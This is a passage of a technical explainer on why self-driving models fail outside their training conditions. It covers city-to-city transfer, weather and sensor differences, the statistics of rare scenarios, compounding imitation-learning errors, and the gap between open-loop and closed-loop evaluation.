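|---|---|---|
| Foreign data only | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Average size difference added to the output | 16.2% | 3.9% |
| Cars in the training data resized | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Ten labelled local scenes added | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Local data only | 85.3% | 82.5% |

The foreign detectors' main problem in Germany was misjudging the size of vehicles. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least 70%. When the required overlap was below 40%, the foreign detectors did about as well as the local one. They kept predicting sizes typical of their training data. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long, while Germany's was a hatchback of about 4 metres. A box that is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low fills only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 65% of the true box, so it fails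 the 70% test even if its position is perfect.

The size correction needs no local labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues enlarged or shrank each car in the training data, including the lidar points inside its box, by the difference in average size between the training cars and the local cars, and then trained the detector further. Adding that difference to the detector's predicted sizes instead could overcorrect, because the predictions had already moved slightly towards the local sizes. Ten labelled local scenes worked better than either correction in this pair of data sets. The experiment no longer shows what current detectors can do, but it still shows that a large drop in performance does not always mean a detector has failed to notice cars.

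### Driving models in another city

Researchers often train end-to-end models in Boston and test them in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that the path planned by the SparseDrive model differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adapting the model during the test recovered 10% to 36% of the lost accuracy, depending on the district.

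*RoCA* (2025) used the same model and pair of cities, and reported a starting error of only 0.54 metres in Singapore, which an additional training component reduced to 0.49 metres. The two papers' starting errors differ by a factor of about two, so choices in training and scoring seem to matter about as much as the change of city, and only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

Boston's roads are also more demanding than Singapore's, according to *ExpertAD* (2025), which tests transfers in both directions. A model trained in Singapore may therefore do worse in Boston for reasons other than unfamiliarity. A fair test compares it with a model trained on a similar amount of Boston data. Newer benchmarks use different places for training and testing. *CityGen* (2026) trains on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tests on all the Boston ones, while *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trains vision-language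 models on Chinese data and tests them on other countries.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested planning alone, in a closed-loop simulator that supplied nearby vehicles and lanes directly. A planner trained to imitate Boston drivers reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore scenarios, compared with 55% for one trained on Singapore drivers. Unfamiliarity thus explains about 13 points of the Boston planner's 58% failure rate. The paper attributes the Singapore planner's modest result to the limits of imitation with only 3,200 training scenarios.

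They then let copies of the Boston planner practise against each other on maps of Singapore. The copies earned rewards for reaching their goals and penalties for colliding, leaving the road or departing from the original driving style. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94% without any recordings of Singapore drivers. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of scenarios. Practice on Boston maps helped much less. But copies of the planner also drove the other vehicles in the main evaluation, so the result is weaker evidence about traffic with Singapore's human drivers.

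A planner can fail badly where traffic drives on the opposite side of the road from its training data. In one scenario, a planner trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming vehicle after 3.6 seconds. But the planner in *TerraZero* (2026), which trained only on right-hand-traffic maps of US cities and without human recordings, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a planner whose training included Singapore. The likely explanation is that the first planner learned to keep left by imitation, while TerraZero's planner learned from its rewards to follow whatever lanes the map contained. A car that relies on cameras would still have to work out the direction of each lane.

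*TerraZero* also reports low realism scores in Boston and Pittsburgh, but these mostly result from errors in converting the maps. The road edges in the converted maps are so inaccurate that even recorded human drivers count as off the road several times as often as elsewhere.

Some of the most detailed public figures for real roads come from the British developer Wayve. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the company's model lagged at first in the United States, improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data, and reached a 40-fold improvement after 400 more. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a mixture of British, American and German data improved performance in all three countries more than local data alone. In Japan, Wayve says it doubled performance within a month with only 1% local data, according to EVMagz. These results agree with the research on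 the value of a few local examples. However, they do not show how often the car still fails, and Wayve has an interest in presenting expansion as cheap.

### Weather and light

When a detector is trained on a data set with no rain or night scenes, such as KITTI, its inductive bias determines how it behaves in those conditions. Abrecht and colleagues cite experiments in which a change of weather heavily affected a network that estimates distances from images.

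*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examined the effect of light on complete driving models, using 88 frames from Boston and 148 from Singapore. In every model tested, giving the image a night-time style had a greater effect than the pedestrian did. Some response to darkness is sensible, since a careful driver also slows down at night, but it is worrying if the look of the image outweighs a person near the car's path. An artificial night style may be unfamiliar to the models, so the experiment does not measure how they behave on a real dark street.

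The models ranked similarly in the two cities by how much time they left before a possible collision with a pedestrian, with a rank correlation of 0.77. *Beyond the Leaderboard* concludes that a small sample like this can rank models for use in a new setting but cannot predict their actual values there.

Darkness and fog also remove information from the image, so even a detector trained mostly on night scenes would probably make more errors at night than by day. Adding night recordings to the training data cannot remove those errors. Reducing them requires a better sensor, better headlights or a lower speed.

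Bad weather can also change which training examples the car's detector needs. If a wet road halves the available braking force, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 185 metres to stop instead of 93. Its detector must then recognise obstacles at twice the distance, where the public data sets have even fewer labels.

### Sensors that differ or age

Even on a familiar street, a new camera, a different mounting position or a change in image processing alters the input. The effect of such changes is easy to misjudge, as the lidar data studied by Wang, Chen and colleagues illustrate. The Waymo data contain about ten times as many laser points per car as the nuScenes data, which were recorded by vehicles with a single, coarser lidar.

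A detector trained on the Waymo data scored 85.9% on Waymo scenes of moderate difficulty and 28.9% on nuScenes, a drop of 57 points. The scores are based on each car's outline from above and ignore its height. A detector trained on nuScenes scored only 40.7% on nuScenes, so about 45 of the 57 points reflect the harder data and about 12 reflect unfamiliarity. The nuScenes detector scored higher on the Waymo data (68.2%) than on its own. Wang, Chen and colleagues infer that sensor quality matters more when a detector is used than when it is trained.

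Ageing is harder to study in this way because the change is gradual. Abrecht and colleagues list it among the causes of shift over time, along with the seasons and new technology. A developer who keeps testing new software on recordings from new sensors will not notice that the cameras on the road have deteriorated, but fresh recordings from older vehicles would reveal it. Abrecht and colleagues also note that training data from several sensor types and mounting positions can provide natural variation if used carefully.

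### New objects and under-represented people

Electric scooters arrived after many detection data sets were complete. Abrecht and colleagues expect that a detector with no scooter category will generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. That is much better than overlooking the rider, but it can cause the prediction stage to underestimate the rider's speed. At 20 km/h, a scooter covers about 17 metres in three seconds, while a person walking at 5 km/h covers about 4. If the vehicle's planner relies on a prediction of walking pace, the vehicle may pull out across the scooter's path.

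When the software assigns a new object to a familiar category, the harm depends on which category it chooses. If it mistakes a new type of stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still behaves correctly. Developers can add the new object to the training data once they know about it, so it matters how quickly they receive reports from the road.

Even when developers know that some people seldom appear in the data, they may not notice that a detector performs poorly on them. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and a detector misses 30% of wheelchair users but only 1% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is 1.03%, barely above the rate for everyone else. Abrecht and colleagues recommend evaluating such groups separately. The same calculation applies to children or people with darker skin if a detector misses them more often.

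However, separate scores require enough examples of each group. A test set with 10,000 pedestrians would contain about ten wheelchair users, and a detector that misses one in ten wheelchair users would still have a 35% chance of detecting all ten. More examples help with both training and testing, though Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding examples of one group can affect performance on others.

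A model can score poorly on a group for reasons other than the group's rarity in the training data. Abrecht and colleagues cite an analysis of artificial images in which a pedestrian's attributes strongly affected detection. Some attributes, such as dark clothing at night, make a person harder for any detector to identify. *ExpertAD* shows a scene in which a standard driving model missed a traffic officer and planned a path towards them, while a modified version detected the officer and steered clear. Both models had the same camera images, so the officer was detectable, but one scene is not enough to tell whether the first model failed because it lacked similar training examples or because of its design.

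## Why unusual situations do not run out

Even if a developer recorded in the right city, in every season and with the right cameras, the car would still meet situations missing from the recordings. Many of these situations would consist entirely of ordinary things.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes each stretch of driving by its features, such as oncoming traffic or a pedestrian. With n independent yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ classes of scenario, so three features give eight classes and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. If 10,000 cars each drove ten hours a day and met a new class every ten seconds, without any repeats, they would record 36 million classes a day. Seeing all 1.1 trillion would take them 84 years, or twice as long with a 41st feature.

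The real number is smaller, because some features depend on others. For example, a car cannot overtake where there is only one lane. Many combinations also differ only in details that rarely affect driving, such as the colour of a parked car. The calculation shows that no fleet can record every combination, but not how many of the missing ones are dangerous.

### Edge cases and corner cases

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, use "corner case" for a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. They reserve "edge case" for a rare situation that needs specific design attention. This example is also an edge case only if the combination causes trouble that its parts do not, so that the software needs special work to handle it.

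Koopman's later definition covers anything under-represented in the training data, while the 2019 definition covers what the software cannot handle. Something a model has never seen but can handle is therefore counted only under the later definition.

The term "long tail" is even looser. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks the conditions in the nuScenes data set by frequency and counts those beyond the first 80% as long-tail. Since 88% of the scenes are in daylight, all night driving counts as long-tail. Waymo researchers use the same term for situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving.

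### Three kinds of gap

Koopman pictures the training data as two clusters of points, one for dry roads and one for wet roads. A damp road after rain falls between them, and the software may treat it as completely dry or completely wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the software has no basis for its response.

Even a sample from the right distribution can miss rare situations, such as spilled oil or sand that makes a road slippery on a dry day.

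A developer can send cars out after rain or during a frost, but cannot know when or where to record a rare spill. Tests for distribution shift do not help either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) points out that such a test can correctly report no shift while many valid situations have little or no data.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000. The table uses his example of a billion test miles and extends it to ten billion.

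| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average distance between surprises of any kind | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Kinds found in 1 billion test miles | practically all | 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those | almost none left | 1.01 million miles |
| Kinds found in 10 billion test miles | all | 9.5% |
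| Distance between surprises after fixing those | none left | 1.1 million miles |

If a car meets a surprise once every million miles on average, a billion test miles produce about 1,000 surprises. With 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each kind appears about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. With 100,000 equally common kinds, nearly every surprise is the first of its kind. Fixing 1,000 kinds leaves 99,000, each occurring once per 100 billion miles on average, so the car still meets a surprise about every 1.01 million miles. Halving the original rate of surprises would take about 69 billion test miles.

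These figures assume that every fix works and causes no new fault, which Koopman, Kane and Black consider unrealistic. However, in his slides Koopman describes the real world as a "Heavy Tail Distribution" with a question mark. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he says only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it.

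Whether a developer's mileage target is sufficient depends on how many kinds of unusual situation exist. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, estimated that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Electrek reports that Musk had earlier named 6 billion miles, and that Tesla has since reached 10 billion miles of supervised driving. That distance would be ample if there were only Koopman's 100 kinds of situation, but nearly useless if there were 100,000.

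Tesla also runs a small unsupervised taxi service, which by July 2026 had reportedly covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). A car that met a dangerous, unexpected situation once every million miles on average would still have a 68% chance of driving that far without meeting one.

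### Estimating what the data have missed

The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of event not yet seen in the data. A kind with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being absent from n independent events. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds, as Berend and Kontorovich (2011) note in *The Missing Mass Problem*. In Koopman's example, the expected missing mass after 1,000 surprises is about 0.004% if there are 100 kinds of surprise and 99% if there are 100,000.

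Nobody knows these probabilities for real traffic, but a log of events can provide an estimate. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a company has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 800 of them are the only one of their kind, that chance is about 8%.

To see why, remove one event at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 events only if it is one of the 800, and the chance of that is 8%.

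The estimate does not depend on how common each kind of event is, but it does assume that events are independent and that their mix does not change. Koopman, Kane and Black give several examples where independence fails, including blizzards and the costumes pedestrians wear at Halloween. A log of summer driving would contain none of those costumes, however many miles it covered. The estimate is also a share of unusual events and does not account for how much harm each could do.

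Ecologists use similar methods to forecast how many new species they will find with further sampling. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts how the naturalist Corbet trapped one specimen each of 118 butterfly species, two each of 74, three each of 44, and so on. The statisticians Good and Toulmin forecast the number of new species in a second period of equal length as 118 − 74 + 44 − …, which comes to 75. A fleet operator could forecast new kinds of event in the same way, though the formula becomes unstable when the second period is much longer than the first.

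How quickly the missing mass shrinks depends on how the frequencies fall off. In a power law with exponent s, the frequency of the kth most common kind is proportional to 1/kˢ. After n events, the kinds still missing are mostly those with a probability below about 1/n, which are the ones ranked beyond roughly n^(1/s). Adding up their probabilities gives a missing mass proportional to

n^(−(s−1)/s)

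Halving it therefore takes 2^(s/(s−1)) times as much data. The table applies this to the log with 800 kinds seen once.

| Exponent s | Data needed to halve the missing mass | Data needed to reduce it from 8% to 1% | Total kinds in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 64 times | 1,600 |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 512 times | 1,200 |
| 1.2 | 64 times | about 262,000 times | 960 |

The last column shows how to estimate the exponent s from the log. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) proves that, for distributions of this type, the share of observed kinds that appear only once approaches 1/s as the data grow. If 800 of 1,600 kinds appear once, s is about 2. If 800 of 960 do, s is about 1.2. Both logs have an estimated missing mass of 8%, but reducing it takes far more data in the second case.

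A heavy tail makes the missing mass easier to estimate. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the relative error of the Good-Turing estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2s)), which is faster when s is smaller and the tail is heavier. No other method can do much better. A company could therefore know quite precisely how much its data is missing and still have no affordable way to record the missing situations.

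The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes the stronger claim that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. This is nearly true for an exponent of 1.2 but too strong for an exponent of 2, where a growing fleet could quadruple its data several times.

### Why rare examples teach a model so little

Recording a rare event does not ensure that a model learns from it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity is the main difficulty and that the shape of the distribution is "not essential". Even with Koopman's 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of mostly ordinary driving would contain only about ten examples of each.

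Their argument is about the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the model's weights. Training estimates it by averaging the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Suppose only a small share ρ of the examples are safety-critical, and the adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then add only noise to the estimate.

If ordinary examples typically produce adjustments as large as those from critical ones, the variance of the full average is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the critical examples contributed, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. When one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the typical error at least a thousand times. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, matching the precision of the critical examples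 alone would take at least a million times as many examples.

Liu and Feng present both conditions as simplifications that need not hold strictly in practice. The condition on the size of the adjustments holds best at the start of training, when the weights are still random. The factor of a million therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how badly current driving software learns.

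Perception and prediction have related problems. In perception, common objects can outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data handle ratios below about a thousand to one. In prediction, Liu and Feng (2022) note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that an error of 1 in 10,000 in a probability would be harmless in most applications. For an event with a probability of 1 in a million, that error is a hundred times the probability itself.

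Training only on the critical events would reduce the noise but requires identifying them first. According to the 2022 paper, crashes alone are not enough, because the model also needs near misses to learn which actions prevented a crash.

The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because safer cars produce fewer critical events. The 2022 paper also describes a "dilemma zone", in which cars are not yet safe enough for large-scale use but need data from large-scale use to improve. Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, which shows that a company can get past this point within limited areas. However, human drivers have roughly one fatal event per 100 million miles, so even at their rate we would expect only about two fatal events over that distance.

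### Attempts to measure the tail

One of the few public measurements from a robotaxi fleet comes from Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual situations, using hand-written rules and a model that interprets images and text. The search flagged 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that material, or about 0.03% of all driving, which is roughly one mile in 3,100.

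This figure estimates how often the fleet met something that Waymo's search could recognise as unusual. The reviewers removed false alarms but did not look for situations that the search had missed. The paper sorts the results into 11 broad categories, including construction, cyclists, debris and "others". It does not count the distinct kinds that appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate cannot be calculated from it.

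Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, says that less than 1% of its fleet's data is helpful, according to Tech Brew. *nuReasoning* (2026) contains 20,000 clips of long-tail driving but states that its categories do not reflect how often such events occur naturally.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds that a form of power law describes the behaviour of human-driven and automated vehicles much better than a bell curve does, especially for rare, risky behaviour. This is good evidence that extreme behaviour is more common than a bell curve predicts. But the result does not show how many kinds of situation exist, because very hard braking, for example, is an extreme value of a familiar quantity and not a new kind of situation.

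Counting kinds also requires deciding where one kind ends and the next begins. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort three-second scenes from German motorways into three catalogues, with 64, 128 and 253 categories. To test completeness, they added an imaginary category that makes up 0.1% of scenes and simulated random draws until every category had appeared.

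For 95% confidence, the catalogue with 64 categories required 3,853 scenes, the one with 128 29,986, and the one with 253 35,773. The researchers' set of about 14,000 scenes would therefore count as complete with 64 categories but incomplete with 128, although the traffic was the same. If the imaginary category made up only one scene in 100,000, all three catalogues required about 300,000 scenes, because the number depended almost entirely on how long that category took to appear.

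*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) shows that the same motorway recordings can reach 100% coverage under certain conditions when ten categories are defined in advance. Finer descriptions create more categories to cover. When Pal and colleagues described 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors by activity alone, they got 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78.

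With each refinement, a larger share of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. In a still finer description, the share reached about 95%. The percentage depends as much on how finely the states are described as on how the wearers behaved. The same objection applies to any claim about the number of edge cases in traffic, including the 8% in the log example.

For safety, two situations should count as different kinds if the software can succeed in one and fail in the other. The category "pedestrian beside a stop sign" is too broad because it includes both the road worker and the person resting a hand on the pole. It would look well covered even if the data contained no road workers. Distinguishing every shade of clothing, however, would create thousands of gaps that make no difference to safety. Engineers can draw some boundaries from experience, but they discover others only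 when the software fails.

### One response for many surprises

A car can use the same response for many kinds of surprise. Braking for any solid object in its path deals with a sofa, a deer and a fallen tree, whether or not the training data contained them. If such a rule handled 99% of Koopman's 100,000 kinds, the remaining 1,000 would produce a surprise every 100 million miles, instead of every million. A billion miles of testing and fixing increased the interval to only 1.01 million miles.

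This is the best argument against using the number of kinds to measure danger. It also means missing mass is an upper limit on how often unseen kinds cause failures, since the software may handle many of them correctly. The remaining 1,000 kinds would still be hard to eliminate one at a time. Each would appear once per 100 billion miles, so another billion test miles would reveal only about ten of them.

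A general response also has to suit the situation. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general vision software handles strange sights, such as a person carrying a disco ball, fairly well. He considers situations harder when they require reasoning about human behaviour. Stopping for the road worker's sign is correct, but the car must also stay stopped. Xu and colleagues point out that in some emergencies a car might reasonably drive partly off the road.

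Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with space to drive between them. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then realised that the dog was on its hind legs because it was straining against a leash he could not see. A car that brakes only for detected obstacles would have treated the gap as clear.

Human drivers also meet new situations. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and Olson says a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons can reason through situations they have never seen. Koopman, Kane and Black put the US traffic death rate in 2016 at one per 85 million miles, though each driver had seen only a tiny fraction of what can happen on the road. Safe driving therefore cannot require an example of every situation.

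New human drivers bring years of experience with objects and people, which a set of driving recordings does not contain. Their mistakes are also less uniform than those of cars running the same software. If 1,000 people meet the same strange scene, they will respond in different ways, and many will slow down and get through it, even if clumsily. Cars that run the same software share its defects, so a storm or Halloween can expose those defects in all of them on the same evening, before anyone has time to prepare a fix.

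## How a car's own errors take it into unfamiliar states

Unfamiliar input can come from a driving model's own errors as well as from the car's surroundings, because each steering command changes what the cameras record next. Suppose a model trained on careful drivers, who keep to the middle of the lane, steers slightly too far left. The next image shows the lane from a position that is rare in the training data, so the next command is more likely to be wrong and may take the car further left. This can happen even on a street that the training data cover well. As with other gaps in the data, an ordinary test set does not reveal the problem.

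### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the combined effect of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result and proposes a remedy.

Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let each decision have a penalty between 0 and 1. Let e be the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Until its first error, the model is in those states too, so the chance of any error during the drive is at most eT. After the first error, the model may be in states without training examples, where e does not measure its behaviour. In the worst case, every decision then has a penalty of 1, for a total of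 up to T. The expected penalty therefore exceeds the expert's by at most eT × T = eT².

One minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives T = 600. If e is 0.0001, the chance of an error during the minute is about 6%, and the bound is 0.06 × 600 = 36. If errors had no effect on later decisions, the expected cost would be 0.06.

These are worst-case figures. The total reaches 36 only if all the errors fall at the start of the minute and the model never recovers. If the errors were spread evenly, the total would be about 18, still with no recovery. In practice, a car that has drifted ten centimetres usually still has a familiar view of the lane and returns to the middle.

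For steering, however, the bound can also be too optimistic. It counts how often the model's action differs from the expert's, which suits a choice between left and right. A steering angle almost never matches exactly, so e would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measure the size of the error and prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even if the vehicle settles down by itself after a disturbance. In their example, two vehicles respond differently to the controls, and the recordings are not enough to tell which one the model is driving. Imitating the expert closely then destabilises one of them.

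The proof covers models whose output is a smooth, fixed function of the current state. Models that commit to several actions at a time, or that generate varied actions, can avoid the exponential growth in this example. Plain imitation also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

### Corrections in the states the model reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains a model on recordings of an expert. The model then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the model and repeats the process. After several rounds, the developer keeps the version that performs best in validation.

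DAgger guarantees that the model's cost over T decisions exceeds the expert's by at most ueT plus a constant. The error rate e is measured in the states that the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. The main term comes from considering a drive in which the model makes the first k decisions and the expert makes the rest. Giving the model one more decision adds at most u, and only if its action differs from the expert's. This happens at an average rate of e, so handing over all T decisions adds at most ueT on average.

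If u is 1, the main term for the one-minute drive is 0.06. If the expert needs three seconds to bring the car back, with a penalty of 1 per decision, u is 30 and the term is 1.8. If the wrong action puts the car in a ditch, u can be as high as 600, and the term is 36 again. The guarantee also requires that some model of the chosen type can reach a low e over all the collected states. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

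Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A model trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike. A model trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a second game, the imitating model often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free.

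DAgger is hard to use on real roads because it relies on an expert. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that the need for manual labels limits how far DAgger can scale. A developer also cannot put a driver into dangerous states just to record the driver's corrections.

### Copying the previous action

A model can also imitate the expert accurately by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard in its camera image can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This works well on recordings, but on the road the light stays off until something else applies the brake, so the model can't use it to decide when to start braking.

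*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the most common form of causal confusion, in which a model learns to repeat the previous action. A driver who brakes 20 times in an hour starts or stops braking at 40 of 36,000 decisions. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action is right 99.9% of the time in an ordinary test, but if it drives the car itself, starting with the brake off, it never brakes.

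Extra information can make a model drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a near-photorealistic video game, in which researchers trained the same network with and without the car's past positions. The version with past positions predicted held-out recordings better, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

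More recordings of the same kind do not solve this, because the misleading pattern holds in all of them. de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs. They then find the right set by letting versions of the network drive, or by asking an expert about the states where the versions disagree most. This took far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but they tested it on simple control tasks and games. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) changes the driving model so that one branch must plan from the scene without information about the car's own motion. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one form of causal confusion works for another, apart from repeatedly asking an expert, which is laborious.

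### Perturbed training paths

Waymo tried an easier way to supply the missing states. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) had 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth, but found that imitation alone was not enough. The model would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it. They therefore shifted the car's recorded position by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They also penalised planned paths that led to a collision or left the road. In half of the examples they hid the car's past motion, explaining that a model that copied it might stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down.

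In 20 simulated tests that started with the car out of position on the approach to a bend, the model trained without perturbed paths never recovered. With them, it recovered in about half of the tests, those with lower starting speeds. It recovered in all 20 once the researchers also added the penalties and gave imitation less weight. The final model drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning.

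### Training in closed loop

Developers have to choose perturbed paths in advance, so the paths may not match the errors the model later makes. In closed-loop training, the model drives in a simulator and learns from the states it reaches. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), from Mercedes-Benz and several universities, replay recorded traffic while the model controls the car. The model's reward falls as the car deviates from the recorded driver's position and speed, so no expert has to label the new states.

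In tests on the nuPlan planning benchmark, with simulated traffic that reacted to the car, the same small network scored 32.4 out of 100 after ordinary imitation and 86.5 after closed-loop training. Changing the network's size had much less effect. However, the best earlier imitation planner, with about six times as many weights, scored 83.3, so closed-loop training is not the only way to get a high score.

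The advantage was clearer when Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the steering and acceleration. Their model still scored above 82, while a planner that had trained with perturbed paths fell to nearly 40. Closed-loop training also seems to reduce causal confusion. Information about the car's own motion improved their model, whereas it had lowered the other planner's score by nearly ten points.

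But the model scored 37 on 80 nuPlan scenes modified to include unusual interactions, while one older planner scored 49. Practice in ordinary scenes exposes the model to the states its own errors lead to, but to few new kinds of situation.

The nuPlan models receive a list of objects and lanes instead of images. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of DAgger to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that uses images from a front camera. They let openpilot drive in AlpaSim, a simulator that recreates recorded streets as images. A program with access to the map then calculated a path back to the lane from each suitable state openpilot reached.

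In each of 433 test scenes, a model scored zero if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route. The original openpilot scored zero in 247 scenes, partly because it could not follow a route through junctions. Training on human recordings, with a route input added, reduced this to 91, and closed-loop training reduced it to 35. Closed-loop training cut failures from leaving the road or route from 56 to 16, but front collisions stayed at 15. Its corrections targeted the car's path and did not teach it to slow down. Gao and colleagues chose their method using these 433 scenes, so 35 may be too low, although an earlier version came third in a competition with hidden test scenes.

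Reinforcement learning can include deliberately difficult traffic. In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to make a nearby car brake suddenly or cut in during training. In difficult tests in one simulated town, the resulting driving system crashed in 13% of runs, compared with 37% and 50% for two other methods. The gains in two other towns were smaller, and the results in normal traffic were mixed. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning of this general kind is hard to tune and often works less well outside the simulator.

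### Why a good plan on a recording can mislead

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording, and the output never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions affect its later inputs, so its errors can compound. Open-loop tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they can rank models wrongly. In the ChauffeurNet experiments, the model trained by imitation alone followed the recorded paths more closely than the final model, but the final model drove far better.

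*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for the disagreement. Open-loop tests use only the states the expert visited, and they often penalise a safe alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. They also leave out how other road users would react.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for the same models on open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven models, the average distance from the recorded path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop score, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The model with the smallest average distance had the second-worst closed-loop score.

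NAVSIM's open-loop scores did much better. Their correlation with closed-loop scores was 0.90 across eight models, but one very cautious model fell from third place to fifth because the closed-loop test penalised slow driving. The results of Gao and colleagues are less favourable to NAVSIM:

| Model | NAVSIM score | Average score in AlpaSim (0 to 1) | Scenes scored zero, of 433 |
|---|---|---|---|
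| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 299 |
| TransFuser, trained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.77 | 63 |
| Lao Siji, trained in AlpaSim | 88.5 | 0.91 | 35 |
| openpilot, original | 82.0 | 0.38 | 247 |

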